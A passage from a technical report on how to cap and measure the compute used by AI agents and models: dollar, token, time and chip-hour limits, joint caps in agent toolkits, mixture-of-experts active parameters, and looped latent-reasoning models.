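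| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

These shares imply that a cached token costs about a tenth as much as a new input token. If the provider charged the full input price for cached tokens, the same runs would cost 3.4 times as much, so a $10 cap would end many runs that now cost $3.

Subscriptions make the price of a task even harder to define. For a customer who pays $200 a month, each task costs $20 if they complete ten and $0.50 if they complete 400. Until the customer reaches the plan's usage limit, one more task costs nothing, so a money cap on that task has no effect. A money cap has no effect on free offers either. Gundlach and colleagues removed models with a listed price of zero from their data because they took these to be promotions.

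A developer that runs its own model pays for chips, electricity and staff instead of the list price. If some chips would otherwise be idle, an extra run may cost little more than the electricity. If a rule capped the developer's spending per task, it could choose an accounting method that made each run look cheap. It could also loosen a cap on its customers' spending by cutting its prices.

### Thinking costs more than its arithmetic

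Money and operations can also diverge within a single price list. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) estimated both for a 4-billion-parameter model that chooses from a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a complaint. Without thinking, the model reads about 650 tokens and picks an option directly. With thinking, it first writes out its reasoning, up to a set limit.

| Limit on thinking | Tokens written, on average | Operations per decision | Price per million decisions |
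|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 0 | 4.8 trillion | $30 |
| 1,024 tokens | 711 | 11.1 trillion | $194 |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,822 | 21.1 trillion | $450 |

Thinking therefore multiplied the operations by 2.3 to 4.4 but the price by 6.5 to 15. With $10, a user could buy about 333,000 decisions without thinking or 22,000 with the most thinking. A cap on operations that allowed 333,000 decisions without thinking would allow 76,000 with the most thinking.

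The gap comes from Li and Wagle's assumption that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, which is a typical ratio. If output cost four times as much, the price would rise by 5.4 to 12 times. Providers have a good reason to charge more for output, since a chip spends much longer on each output token. A money cap therefore reflects chip use better than an operation count does, but it allows less arithmetic for a model that generates reasoning than for one that mostly processes input.

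The price of an operation also varies with the size of the model. Li and Wagle note that the provider Fireworks AI charges a standard $0.20 per million tokens for models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. At that price, $10 buys about four times as many operations with the largest of these models as with the smallest.

### Adjusting the cap as prices fall

One way to handle falling prices is to lower the cap in line with them, much as governments raise pensions with inflation. If the price of an operation falls 30% per year, a $10 cap would have to drop to $7 after one year and $4.90 after two to keep the number of operations constant. To keep performance constant at Epoch's rate of price decline, it would have to drop to $0.77 and then $0.06.

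The difficulty is choosing the rate. Suppose the cap runs for two years. If the price of the relevant ability falls 31-fold per year and the index is set for 5-fold, the cap will end up about 38 times too loose. If the price falls only 1.7-fold per year and the index is set for 13-fold, the cap will end up about 58 times too tight. Even a careful index can be revised after someone has used it. Zhu's first version implied a fall of 52% per year, but the later version reduced this to 40%, mainly by leaving out a month in which the price source had changed.

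An index also lags, since a new model can suddenly make a task much cheaper. Updating the cap every month would help, but then users couldn't plan far ahead. Indexing is more practical for operations, where the trend is slower and steadier. It would probably work for performance only if someone regularly measured the cost of the tasks the cap is meant to cover.

### Freezing the price list

A tester could instead list the models' prices on one day and keep using that list, as economists do when they compare output in constant prices. A token from a given model would then always count for the same amount, whatever discount or subscription the customer had. This solves the problem of price cuts for models on the list.

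But new models also need a price. If the tester uses the launch price, the developer again has some control over the cap. If the tester sets the price by the model's size, the developer has to reveal the size. A simpler list could give every model the same input price and the same output price, but that would be a token cap that weights output more heavily, and it would treat large and small models alike.

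The ratio between input and output prices can also determine which of two tasks costs more, as *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves. Suppose one task takes 100,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, and another takes 20,000 of input and 12,000 of output. The first task costs more until the price of an output token reaches eight times that of an input token, and above that ratio the second costs more.

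Using a frozen price list also removes some of the appeal of a money limit. After two years of price cuts, "$10 at 2026 prices" may be far from the actual bill, so a user who cares about spending would need a second limit in current dollars.

### Charging by chip time

The third reply is to count accelerator-hours, the number of AI chips working on a task multiplied by the hours they run. This removes the effects of profit margins, promotions and subscriptions but still accounts for parallel work, since a hundred chips use up the budget a hundred times as fast as one. It also limits computation, because an H100 can do at most about 3.6 quintillion operations in an hour, whatever software it runs.

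The limit can be very loose when a chip serves few users, because the chip then spends most of its time waiting for memory. In Erdil's example of Llama 3.1 405B, a million tokens take about 0.65 chip-hours in the economical setup and about 110 in the fastest. A customer can't tell from the answer how many others were sharing the chip, so the provider would have to report each customer's share.

A cap that covers different chips also needs a rate for converting between them. By Cerebras's advertised figure, its wafer does about 125 times as many operations per second as an H100, but the wafer reads memory more than 6,000 times as fast. An hour on one wafer could therefore count as 125 H100-hours or 6,000, depending on whether the task mostly needs arithmetic or memory reads. Rental prices would give a single rate, but the cap would then change with the market.

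## The case for setting several limits at once

Each unit leaves out something that another one counts. A token cap doesn't cover the use of a rented chip, a time limit doesn't cover how many copies run at once, and a money limit doesn't cover anything free. A tester can set all three limits, because software can keep three running totals as easily as one and stop the run when any of them reaches its limit.

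### Curves instead of single scores

The argument over units began with how to report results. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, because longer reasoning and teams of agents keep improving performance as they use more inference. He proposed plotting performance against computation instead. In an essay the same year, he accepted that tokens, cost and time each mislead in different ways, but argued that a plot against any of them is more informative than a single score.

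For example, suppose model A scores 40% with 1 million tokens, 50% with 3 million and 60% with 10 million, while model B scores 50% with 1 million and 52% with 10 million. If only one score is reported for each model, B looks better at 1 million tokens and A at 10 million. Plotting each model's score against tokens shows both results and that A is still improving.

Now suppose A's tokens cost $1 per million and B's cost $5. B then needs $5 to score 50%, and A scores higher for the same money. Measuring in dollars removes B's lead at that budget, but A still gains a lot from extra spending and B gains almost nothing. Brown's claim therefore holds for how each model responds to a larger budget, but is weaker for which model is ahead.

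METR takes a similar view in a July 2026 note on measuring agents, which treats an agent's score as a function of expenditure, whether in money, tokens or time. Comparing agents with people requires a common unit, such as dollars. METR also asks that expenditure include all costs, such as those of running experiments, which favours measuring the total in money.

A tester can draw the curve by reading off the score at several points in one long run, or by starting separate runs with different budgets. METR warns that the two methods can give different results, because an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. METR doesn't know how large this effect is.

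### The first limit reached ends the run

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set out a joint cap formally. Each resource has a budget b, and c is the amount used so far. The run ends when c reaches b for any one resource, or when time runs out. How close the run is to stopping is then the largest of the fractions used:

utilization = max(elapsed time / time limit, c₁/b₁, c₂/b₂, …)

A run that has used 40% of its tokens, 85% of its time and 20% of its money is at 85%.

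A run with several limits should stop when it reaches any one of them. *Termination*, Microsoft's guide to its AutoGen toolkit, explains that users can join stop conditions with OR, which ends the run when the first is met, or with AND, which ends it only when all are met. Three limits joined with AND are weaker than any one of them alone. With AND, an agent using a free model would never stop, because it would never reach its money limit.

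Suppose a task has limits of 5 million output tokens, two hours and $20. One system is a large model that writes 50 tokens per second at $25 per million tokens. The other is a small model that writes 100 tokens per second at $0.50 per million, but runs as a hundred copies. For simplicity, input is free. The table also shows the large model running as ten copies.

| System | Tokens written | Time taken | Cost | Limit that stops it |
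|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, one copy | 360,000 | 2 hours | $9 | Time |
| Large model, ten copies | 800,000 | 27 minutes | $20 | Money |
| Small model, a hundred copies | 5 million | 8 minutes | $2.50 | Tokens |

The single large model could run for almost 28 hours and cost $125 if only tokens were limited, and the small copies could write 72 million tokens if only time were limited.

The three limits also imply exchange rates, which determine which limit each system reaches first. Five million tokens for $20 is $4 per million, so a system that costs more than that reaches the dollar limit before the token limit. A system that spends more than $10 an hour reaches the dollar limit before the time limit, and one that writes more than about 700 tokens per second reaches the token limit before the time limit.

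Systems under the same joint cap can still do different amounts of computation. If the large model has 400 billion parameters and the small one 8 billion, and both use all of them on every token, the single large copy does about 3.6 times as many operations as the hundred small ones. Under the token limit alone, it would have done 50 times as many. The joint cap narrows the gap only because of the speeds and prices in this example. With ten small copies instead of a hundred, the large model does eight times as many operations as the small ones.

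### What a second limit closes

The next table shows which limits count the extra work when a system finds a way to do more. It applies if the software has a record of every model call and every bill.

| Way to do more | Tokens | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run many copies at once | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pay for a faster service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switch to a larger, more expensive model | No | Only if it is slower | Yes |
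| Run a long program on a rented chip | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use a free model for a long time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run many programs at once on computers the user already owns | No | No | No |
| Split the job into several sessions | No | No | No |

At least one of the three limits catches each of the first five, but the last two remain possible under all three. A time limit ends the programs on the user's own computers, but it doesn't restrict how many run before then. Splitting the job gets around the limits if the software starts each session with a new budget. Docker's *Budget*, which documents the limits in its agent toolkit, describes this as a ceiling per session, not a lifetime quota. The three limits also wouldn't reliably catch a model that does more computation per token at the same speed and price.

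A single limit is enough to prevent many expensive failures. Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents with no cap kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. At that average rate, a $50 cap alone would have stopped them in about 17 minutes, and a two-hour limit alone would have kept the bill under $400.

### Which toolkits allow several limits

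Limits on several resources are already common in software for running agents. Ye and Tan compared eight toolkits and found that all could limit time and the number of rounds. Seven fully supported token limits and the eighth partly supported them, but none offered a cost budget.

Other toolkits do limit cost. AISI's *Setting Limits* describes six kinds of limit in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, which METR recommends for new evaluation projects. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a turn limit and a dollar limit in the company's Agent SDK, a package for building agents. *Agent libOS* (2026) presents a research system that also counts each program's usage against the program that started it, and so on up the chain.

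| Toolkit | Limits a user can combine |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens, money |
| Docker's toolkit | Working time, tokens, money |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Turns, money |
| AutoGen | Time, tokens, messages |
| Agent libOS | Model calls, tool calls, tokens, processor time, elapsed time of subprocesses, data read and written |

Limits with the same name can behave differently. In Inspect, working time excludes waiting, such as for a busy server or a person's approval. It can also miss work done in the background during a wait, so AISI advises users always to set a clock limit as well. Its example pairs 10 minutes of working time with 30 minutes on the clock. Docker's time limit does count parallel work. It adds up the time each agent spends on its turns, so, taken literally, ten agents working at once for one minute use ten minutes.

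The toolkits also differ in how they handle a model with no listed price. Docker shows a warning and counts the model's cost as zero, so its use doesn't count toward the cost limit. AISI's software reports an error if a user sets a cost limit and any model lacks a price.

A budget can also combine the resources into one total. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap that covers tokens at list price, web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at $0.08 an hour. This is simple, but how tightly the cap limits each resource depends on its price. A $10 cap would allow up to 125 hours of running time, so it does very little to limit time.

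Inspect can also weight tokens, for example by counting a tenth of the input and all of the output. The twenty-round run from the start of the report, with 580,000 input and 10,000 output tokens, would then count as 68,000. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, gave each agent one budget in weighted tokens and another in minutes, and let the agent check how much of each was left.

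### What extra limits cost

Each added limit can stop a run that was about to succeed. If each of three limits alone would wrongly stop 5% of runs, together they would wrongly stop between 5% (if they all stop the same runs) and 15% (if they stop different ones). In an evaluation, these runs look like a lack of ability because, as AISI notes, runs stopped by a limit nearly always score as incorrect.

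Ye and Tan tested three settings on 50 logic puzzles, and their results show how large this effect could be. With no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 26% of runs timed out and 70% succeeded. With medium reasoning and a 90-second limit, 10% timed out and 86% succeeded. They present this as a tradeoff between resources and quality.

If the timed-out runs counted as failures, the model solved 35 of the 37 puzzles it finished under the tight limit and 43 of the 45 it finished under the loose one. Timeouts therefore account for nearly all of the difference in puzzles solved. Some of the puzzles that timed out may have been too hard for the model anyway, so the number it would have solved with more time is uncertain.

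It can also be hard to tell which limit reduced token use. Another of Ye and Tan's experiments limited agents to 50,000 tokens, three rounds of revision and six model calls on each of 70 programming problems. Average use fell to 3,461 tokens, from 34,606 in runs with no token limit and up to six rounds. The success rate fell from 60% to 53%, which could be due to chance.

The token limit can't have stopped any of the 70 limited runs, because even one run of 50,000 tokens would have made the variance at least three times the reported value. The saving must have come from the other limits or from the prompts that told the agents their budget, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

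Comparisons between systems get harder for the same reason. In the worked example, the large model's score would show what it can do in two hours, while the small model's would show what it can do with 5 million tokens, even though both systems had the same limits. A tester should at least report which limit ended each run. Docker's evaluation output does this by recording the limit, the amount used and the maximum.

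Someone also has to choose each limit and keep it up to date. If the price of the large model fell from $25 to $5 per million tokens, its ten copies would run for the full two hours instead of stopping after 27 minutes, and would write 3.6 million tokens instead of 800,000. A sensible approach is to choose one main limit that suits the purpose and set the others high enough that only unusual runs reach them. This reduces false stops but leaves more room for substitution below the higher limits.

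Agents may not plan well for several limits at once. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work within a budget, but each agent manages only one type of resource. The paper leaves joint budgets to future work and says that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

### Enforcing in one unit and reporting in another

A cap has to use a quantity that software can read in time to stop the run. Microsoft, describing a cost-control system called TokenOps, points out that a monthly budget can't stop a runaway agent if the total becomes available only after the run has finished. A quantity used for reporting can be measured after the run, but readers have to be able to compare it.

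Even a live total lags slightly, because the software can count the tokens a model call used only after the call ends. A call that begins just under the limit can therefore end above it. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Anthropic says its session budgets can overshoot by one model request for each agent working in parallel. In the worked example, if every call by the small model writes 5,000 tokens, a hundred copies could exceed the limit by nearly 500,000 tokens, or 10%.

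One way to avoid exceeding a dollar limit is to reserve money before each call. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested software that reserves a cautious estimate of each call's cost, refuses any call that doesn't fit the remaining budget, and releases whatever the call didn't use. The simplest version reserved four to six times the actual cost. At five times, a $20 budget that could pay for forty $0.50 calls would allow only eight to run at once. A more exact estimate brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds per call.

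Parallel agents also have to share one budget safely. In Khan's tests, agents that drew on the same budget without coordination overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent when a lock let only one agent at a time change the total.

None of these problems affects which unit a report can use. A tester can enforce limits on tokens and time, log the usage of each model and tool, and calculate the dollars or operations later. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a public leaderboard for coding agents, charts the tokens each agent used and lets readers change the token prices to recalculate the costs.

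However, no conversion can show what a run would have achieved if the cap had not ended it. A tester who wants to plot scores up to $50 has to set the enforced limits high enough for every system to spend $50. If the agents are told about the higher limits, they may score lower at $10 than if they had planned for a $10 limit.

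## How much computation a token stands for: model size and active parameters

A dense model does about two operations per parameter for each token, not counting attention. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore does about 1.4 quadrillion (1.4 × 10^15) operations to process 100,000 tokens, and one with 70 billion does about 14 quadrillion. The same token cap allows the larger model ten times as much computation.

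Many leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model's total parameter count can be 20 or more times the number active for each token.

### How a mixture-of-experts model handles a token

In each layer of a language model, attention is followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention part but replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure:

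1. A router, which is a small grid of trained numbers, multiplies the token's vector to give every expert a score.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores. The others do no arithmetic for this token.
3. The layer turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1. With two experts and scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.
4. Each chosen expert processes the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

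The next layer routes the token again, using its own router and experts. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 128 experts and uses four of them plus one shared expert for each token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active (Mistral, 2026). The other 998 billion are in the 124 experts that a token skips, so each expert has about 8 billion parameters across all layers. The four chosen experts therefore have about 32 billion, and the remaining 20 billion active parameters, including attention and the shared expert, are used for every token.

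Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, so it needs 10.4 quadrillion operations to process 100,000 tokens, about a quarter less than a dense 70B model. Using its total parameters instead would give 210 quadrillion operations, which is 20 times the active-parameter figure and 15 times the dense model's.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Operations for 100,000 tokens, by active parameters | Same calculation with total parameters |
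|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 1.4 quadrillion | 1.4 quadrillion |
| Dense 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 14 quadrillion | 14 quadrillion |
| Mistral Small 4 | 6.5 billion | 119 billion | 1.3 quadrillion | 24 quadrillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 1.05 trillion | 10.4 quadrillion | 210 quadrillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 9.8 quadrillion | 320 quadrillion |

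The figures for Small 4 come from vLLM's setup guide, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, and those for DeepSeek's model come from Digital Applied (2026).

Sources differ slightly on the active count, possibly because they include different components. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported 49 billion active parameters when Mistral previewed Large 4, which would make the total for 100,000 tokens 9.8 quadrillion operations. For the older Mistral Large 3, NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* gives 41 billion, which combines a 39-billion-parameter language model with a component for reading images. These conventions change the count by about 5%, which matters little compared with a factor of 20.

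### Which size a cap should use

Active parameters are the right measure for limiting computation, because experts that the router skips do no arithmetic. Counting total parameters would include operations that Large 4 never performs. Under a cap of 14 quadrillion operations counted this way, a dense 70B model could process 100,000 tokens, but Large 4 would have to stop after about 6,700, having performed only 5% of the operations the cap allows.

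One reason to count total parameters is memory. The router may choose any expert for the next token, so the server has to keep all of them in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, Large 4's weights take up 525 billion bytes, compared with 26 billion for a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token. A compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Total parameters therefore determine who can run the model and how many copies fit in a data centre.

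They also affect how much the chips have to read from memory when a provider batches many users' tokens. Each token uses four of the 128 experts in each layer, but the next user's token will probably use different ones. If the router picked experts evenly and independently, a batch of B tokens would use a fraction 1 − (1 − 4/128)^B of them. The table applies this formula to Large 4 and compares it with a dense model of 52 billion parameters.

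| Tokens in the batch | Share of the 128 experts in use | Parameters read per pass | Per token | Per token, dense 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 52 billion | 52 billion | 52 billion |
| 8 | 22% | 250 billion | 31 billion | 6.5 billion |
| 32 | 64% | 680 billion | 21 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 128 | 98% | 1.03 trillion | 8 billion | 0.4 billion |

Large 4 reads no more from memory than the dense model when serving a single user, but 20 times as much when serving 128, although the two models still do the same arithmetic. Real routers spread tokens less evenly than assumed here, so the true shares are somewhat lower, though developers usually train routers to spread tokens out. A cap on chip time would therefore reflect total parameters on a busy server and active parameters on a quiet one.

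### What the idle parameters add

Having more total parameters also improves a model's predictions, even though most are idle for any one token. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on the same amount of text and measured their loss, the error in predicting the next token. Total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for active parameters alone.

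Larger models tend to have more of both, so these percentages don't separate the two effects cleanly. The formula that Liew and colleagues fitted to the results does better. With E experts, k of them chosen for each token, and N total parameters:

loss ∝ N^(−0.052) × E^0.023 × k^(−0.018)

If a model has 128 experts of the size Liew and colleagues mostly used, and uses eight per token, doubling the number of experts nearly doubles the total parameters but leaves the arithmetic per token almost unchanged. It lowers the loss by about 1.9%, which by the same formula is as much as making every part of the model about 45% larger would. Doubling the number of experts used per token instead leaves the total parameters unchanged, adds 60% to the arithmetic per token and lowers the loss by about 1.2%.

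A developer can thus get a better model under the same cap on operations by adding experts. Training gives developers another reason to make models sparser. At every training budget that *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) examined, doing so lowered the achievable loss, and the best sparse models had more total parameters and fewer active ones. According to Digital Applied, the active share of parameters fell from 28% in Mixtral 8x7B (2023) to about 5% in DeepSeek V3 (2024) and 3% in DeepSeek V4-Pro. Developers presumably made this change to save money rather than to get around caps, but it would still have made a cap on operations less restrictive.

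The extra experts help with some abilities much more than others. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) held active parameters fixed and added experts. The models got steadily better at recall, but their reasoning levelled off. Mixture-of-experts models memorized a phone book as well as dense models with the same total parameters. Adding experts didn't help models find the shortest path through a random network, but making a dense model wider did. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that one-layer models with experts of a given width can't solve some network problems, however many experts they have, while a slightly wider one-layer dense model can.

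Extra experts can even make reasoning worse. Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer and found that accuracy on trivia questions kept rising as they added experts. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell, although training loss kept improving. Among models with the same training loss, those that did more arithmetic per token reasoned better. Generating 128 answers and taking the most common one raised every model's score, but the models with too many experts still did worse.

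All these models were far smaller than Large 4. Nakamura and colleagues also trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens, so each expert saw less text as the number of experts grew. They note that more data might make sparser models better at reasoning too. The evidence suggests that, roughly, total parameters matter most for what a model knows and active parameters for how well it reasons. A cap based on active parameters would then treat two models with the same active parameter count as equal, even if one knew far more chemistry.

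### When the active count varies

Some models vary the number of experts each token uses, so that an easy token, such as the end of a common phrase, gets less computation than a hard one. One method is to include dummy experts that return the token's vector unchanged. For each dummy the router picks, the token uses one fewer real expert. LongCat-Flash, which the Chinese company Meituan released in 2025, works this way. It has 560 billion parameters and uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of them on each token, with an average of about 27 billion.

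For such a model, 100,000 tokens could take between 3.7 and 6.3 quadrillion operations. A tester who needs a guarantee can count every token at the maximum, which overstates the average by about 16%. A more exact count requires the server to log how many real experts it used, and the average from one kind of text may not hold for another.

Anyone who runs an open model can also change how many experts it uses per token. With eight experts instead of four, Large 4 would have about 84 billion active parameters and do 60% more arithmetic for the same number of tokens. The answers might not improve, since Mistral trained the model to use four, but a developer facing a tight token cap could train the next model to use eight.

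### Equal operations, unequal ability

Even when operations are counted exactly, two models that use the same number can differ in capability. After the preview of Large 4, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks. By the company's own figures, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, while it wrote 30% fewer output tokens. This kind of training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so each token took about as much arithmetic as before.

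Training and inference can therefore partly substitute for each other. The usual estimate of the exchange rate comes from 2023 work by Villalobos and Atkinson, summarized in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. As a rule of thumb, cutting either one by a factor of 10 requires increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. The rate depends on the method. When a system makes many attempts and can check them easily, a millionfold increase in inference can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training. When checking is hard, extra inference can reduce training by at most a factor of 10, which takes about 28 times as much inference.

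A newer estimate comes from the debate over limits on training. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. A model below that limit might match one above it through heavy use of inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) studied this possibility during a fellowship with the team. The resulting post, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

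Ruiloba Portilla grouped published benchmark results by the models' estimated training compute and worked out how many output tokens the best models in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 111,300 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The second count is about 14 times the first, or 1.16 orders of magnitude more, though the post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. Both differences fit Villalobos and Atkinson's rule, but the lower one is easier to defend because it follows from the published counts.

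Making up for less training with more inference probably takes a smaller increase in operations than in tokens, because models with less training also tend to be smaller. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as they do under a common recipe for dense models, a model with a tenth of the training has about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take about 4.5 times as many operations, and 25 times as many tokens would take about 8 times. Real models often depart from that recipe. Ruiloba Portilla also warns that token counts are an imprecise measure of computation and that the training compute of most closed models is an estimate.

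In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off as models use more tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget. A weaker model may therefore never reach some scores, however many tokens it is allowed.

An operation count can reflect little of this difference. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took about nine times as much computation to train as the smaller one, but it has 5.1 billion active parameters against the smaller one's 3.6 billion, so a cap on operations would give the smaller model only 42% more tokens. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but how much extra tokens helped each model depended heavily on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, a given proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller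 model gained more. Each model's gain was calculated from just two effort settings, so the factor of five is rough.

### Converting a token cap for each model

A tester can adjust a token cap for model size by giving each model fewer tokens the more arithmetic it does per token. A limit of 10 quadrillion operations works out as follows:

| Model | Tokens allowed, by active parameters | Tokens allowed, by total parameters |
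|---|---|---|
| Dense 7B | 714,000 | 714,000 |
| Dense 70B | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 769,000 | 42,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 96,000 | 4,800 |

For open models with short contexts, converting tokens to computation by active parameters makes a token cap comparable across models. The conversion corrects a tenfold difference between the two dense models, and the remaining uncertainty about which parameters count as active is around 5%. On long tasks, attention makes any fixed conversion factor inaccurate. For closed models, the developer would have to supply the factor.

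No such factor can make a cap allow different models equal ability. A factor that made the two gpt-oss models equal on SciCode, if one exists, would be wrong on tau2-bench, and a factor measured on the preview of Large 4 would have been out of date three weeks later. A safety cap based on how weak one model is can be far too high for another. If a regulator allowed 1.6 million tokens because the less trained group in Ruiloba Portilla's data needed that many to reach 70%, the other group could reach the same score with 7% of that allowance. The regulator would have to test each new version of a model at its proposed cap, on tasks like the ones that cause concern, and lower the cap if the model did too well.

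## Models that compute without writing tokens

Using the number of active parameters to convert a token count into operations works only if the model uses each of those parameters once per token. Some research models run the same layers many times before they write the next token. Others pass intermediate results forward as vectors without turning them into text. Both are forms of latent reasoning, which lets a model compute for longer without using more of a token cap.

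### Looping the same layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a "recurrent-depth" model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its eight layers form three groups:

1. Two entry layers convert the input tokens into vectors.
2. Four core layers combine the entry layers' output with a second set of vectors, which starts out random, and produce an updated set. The core then runs again on the updated set, for r loops in all, and receives the entry layers' output again each time.
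3. Two exit layers convert the final set into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops, r, for each request because Geiping and colleagues varied it randomly during training, with an average of about 32.

The core has about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 2 billion. Each token takes about 2 × (2 + 1.5r) billion operations, excluding attention. The table combines this formula with the model's scores on three tests: SciQ (science facts), ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text).

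| Loops | Layers per token | Operations for 100,000 tokens | SciQ | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.7 quadrillion | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| 4 | 20 | 1.6 quadrillion | 85% | 23% | 36% |
| 8 | 36 | 2.8 quadrillion | 92% | 33% | 45% |
| 16 | 68 | 5.2 quadrillion | 94% | 34% | 49% |
| 32 | 132 | 10 quadrillion | 94% | 38% | 65% |

The same 100,000 tokens can therefore require 14 times as much arithmetic at 32 loops as at one. At 32 loops, the model does as many operations per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, which matches the paper's upper figure.

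The figure of 50 billion measures how much computation the model does, not how capable it is. Geiping and colleagues found their model roughly comparable to OLMo-7B, an older open model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on about three times as much text.

Extra loops helped most on problems that take several steps. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the model solved none of the problems with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly its answers were scored. Scores on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, barely improved after eight loops. On ARC-Challenge, the gains stopped at 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, at about 20 loops with one example, and at about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

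These stopping points come from the paper's charts and don't fit its score table very well. In the table, ARC-Challenge accuracy without examples in the prompt rises six points between 8 and 32 loops. The chart may use a different scoring method, which would explain that mismatch. The mismatch on HellaSwag is harder to explain, because the paper reports near-peak performance at 8 loops, but the table lists 45% at 8 loops and 65% at 32.

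### How many loops pay

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) uses much smaller models to show why the useful number of loops depends on the task. One model had to determine whether a path connects two points in a network, and its design let information travel only one link per loop. A path of eight links therefore took eight loops, and with seven the model did no better than guessing. It had trained on paths of up to five links and failed at ten links however many loops it ran. Its looped core had fewer than a million parameters, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict what a large model would do.

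Each loop also tends to change the model's internal state less than the one before. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, found that these changes shrank rapidly within 5 to 10 loops in a model the size of GPT-2. Software can therefore stop looping on a token once the result has settled. When Geiping and colleagues tried this, their model used 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics, so two answers of the same length from the same model can take different amounts of arithmetic.

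Looping a block also helps less than adding new layers. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained models with one, two, four and eight loops. They estimated that looping a block r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks, which is 1.9 blocks for four loops and 2.6 for eight. With four loops, a model with 410 million parameters matched one without loops that had 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one without loops that had a billion.

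*LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop from extra loops. Its coding models each have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the one-loop model scored 43.0% and the two-loop model 64.4%, but the models with three and four loops scored 27.6% and 22.4%. The average over ten benchmarks also peaked at two loops.

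Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the way their models run loops in parallel. Normally, each loop has to wait for the previous one. In LoopCoder-v2, each loop after the first starts from the previous loop's result for the preceding token. That result already exists when the model reaches a new token, so the chip can run all the loops in one pass. However, these loops then work from the preceding token's result instead of the current token's. Yang and colleagues argue that this mismatch does about the same harm at every loop while the benefit of each extra loop shrinks, so two loops help and three hurt.

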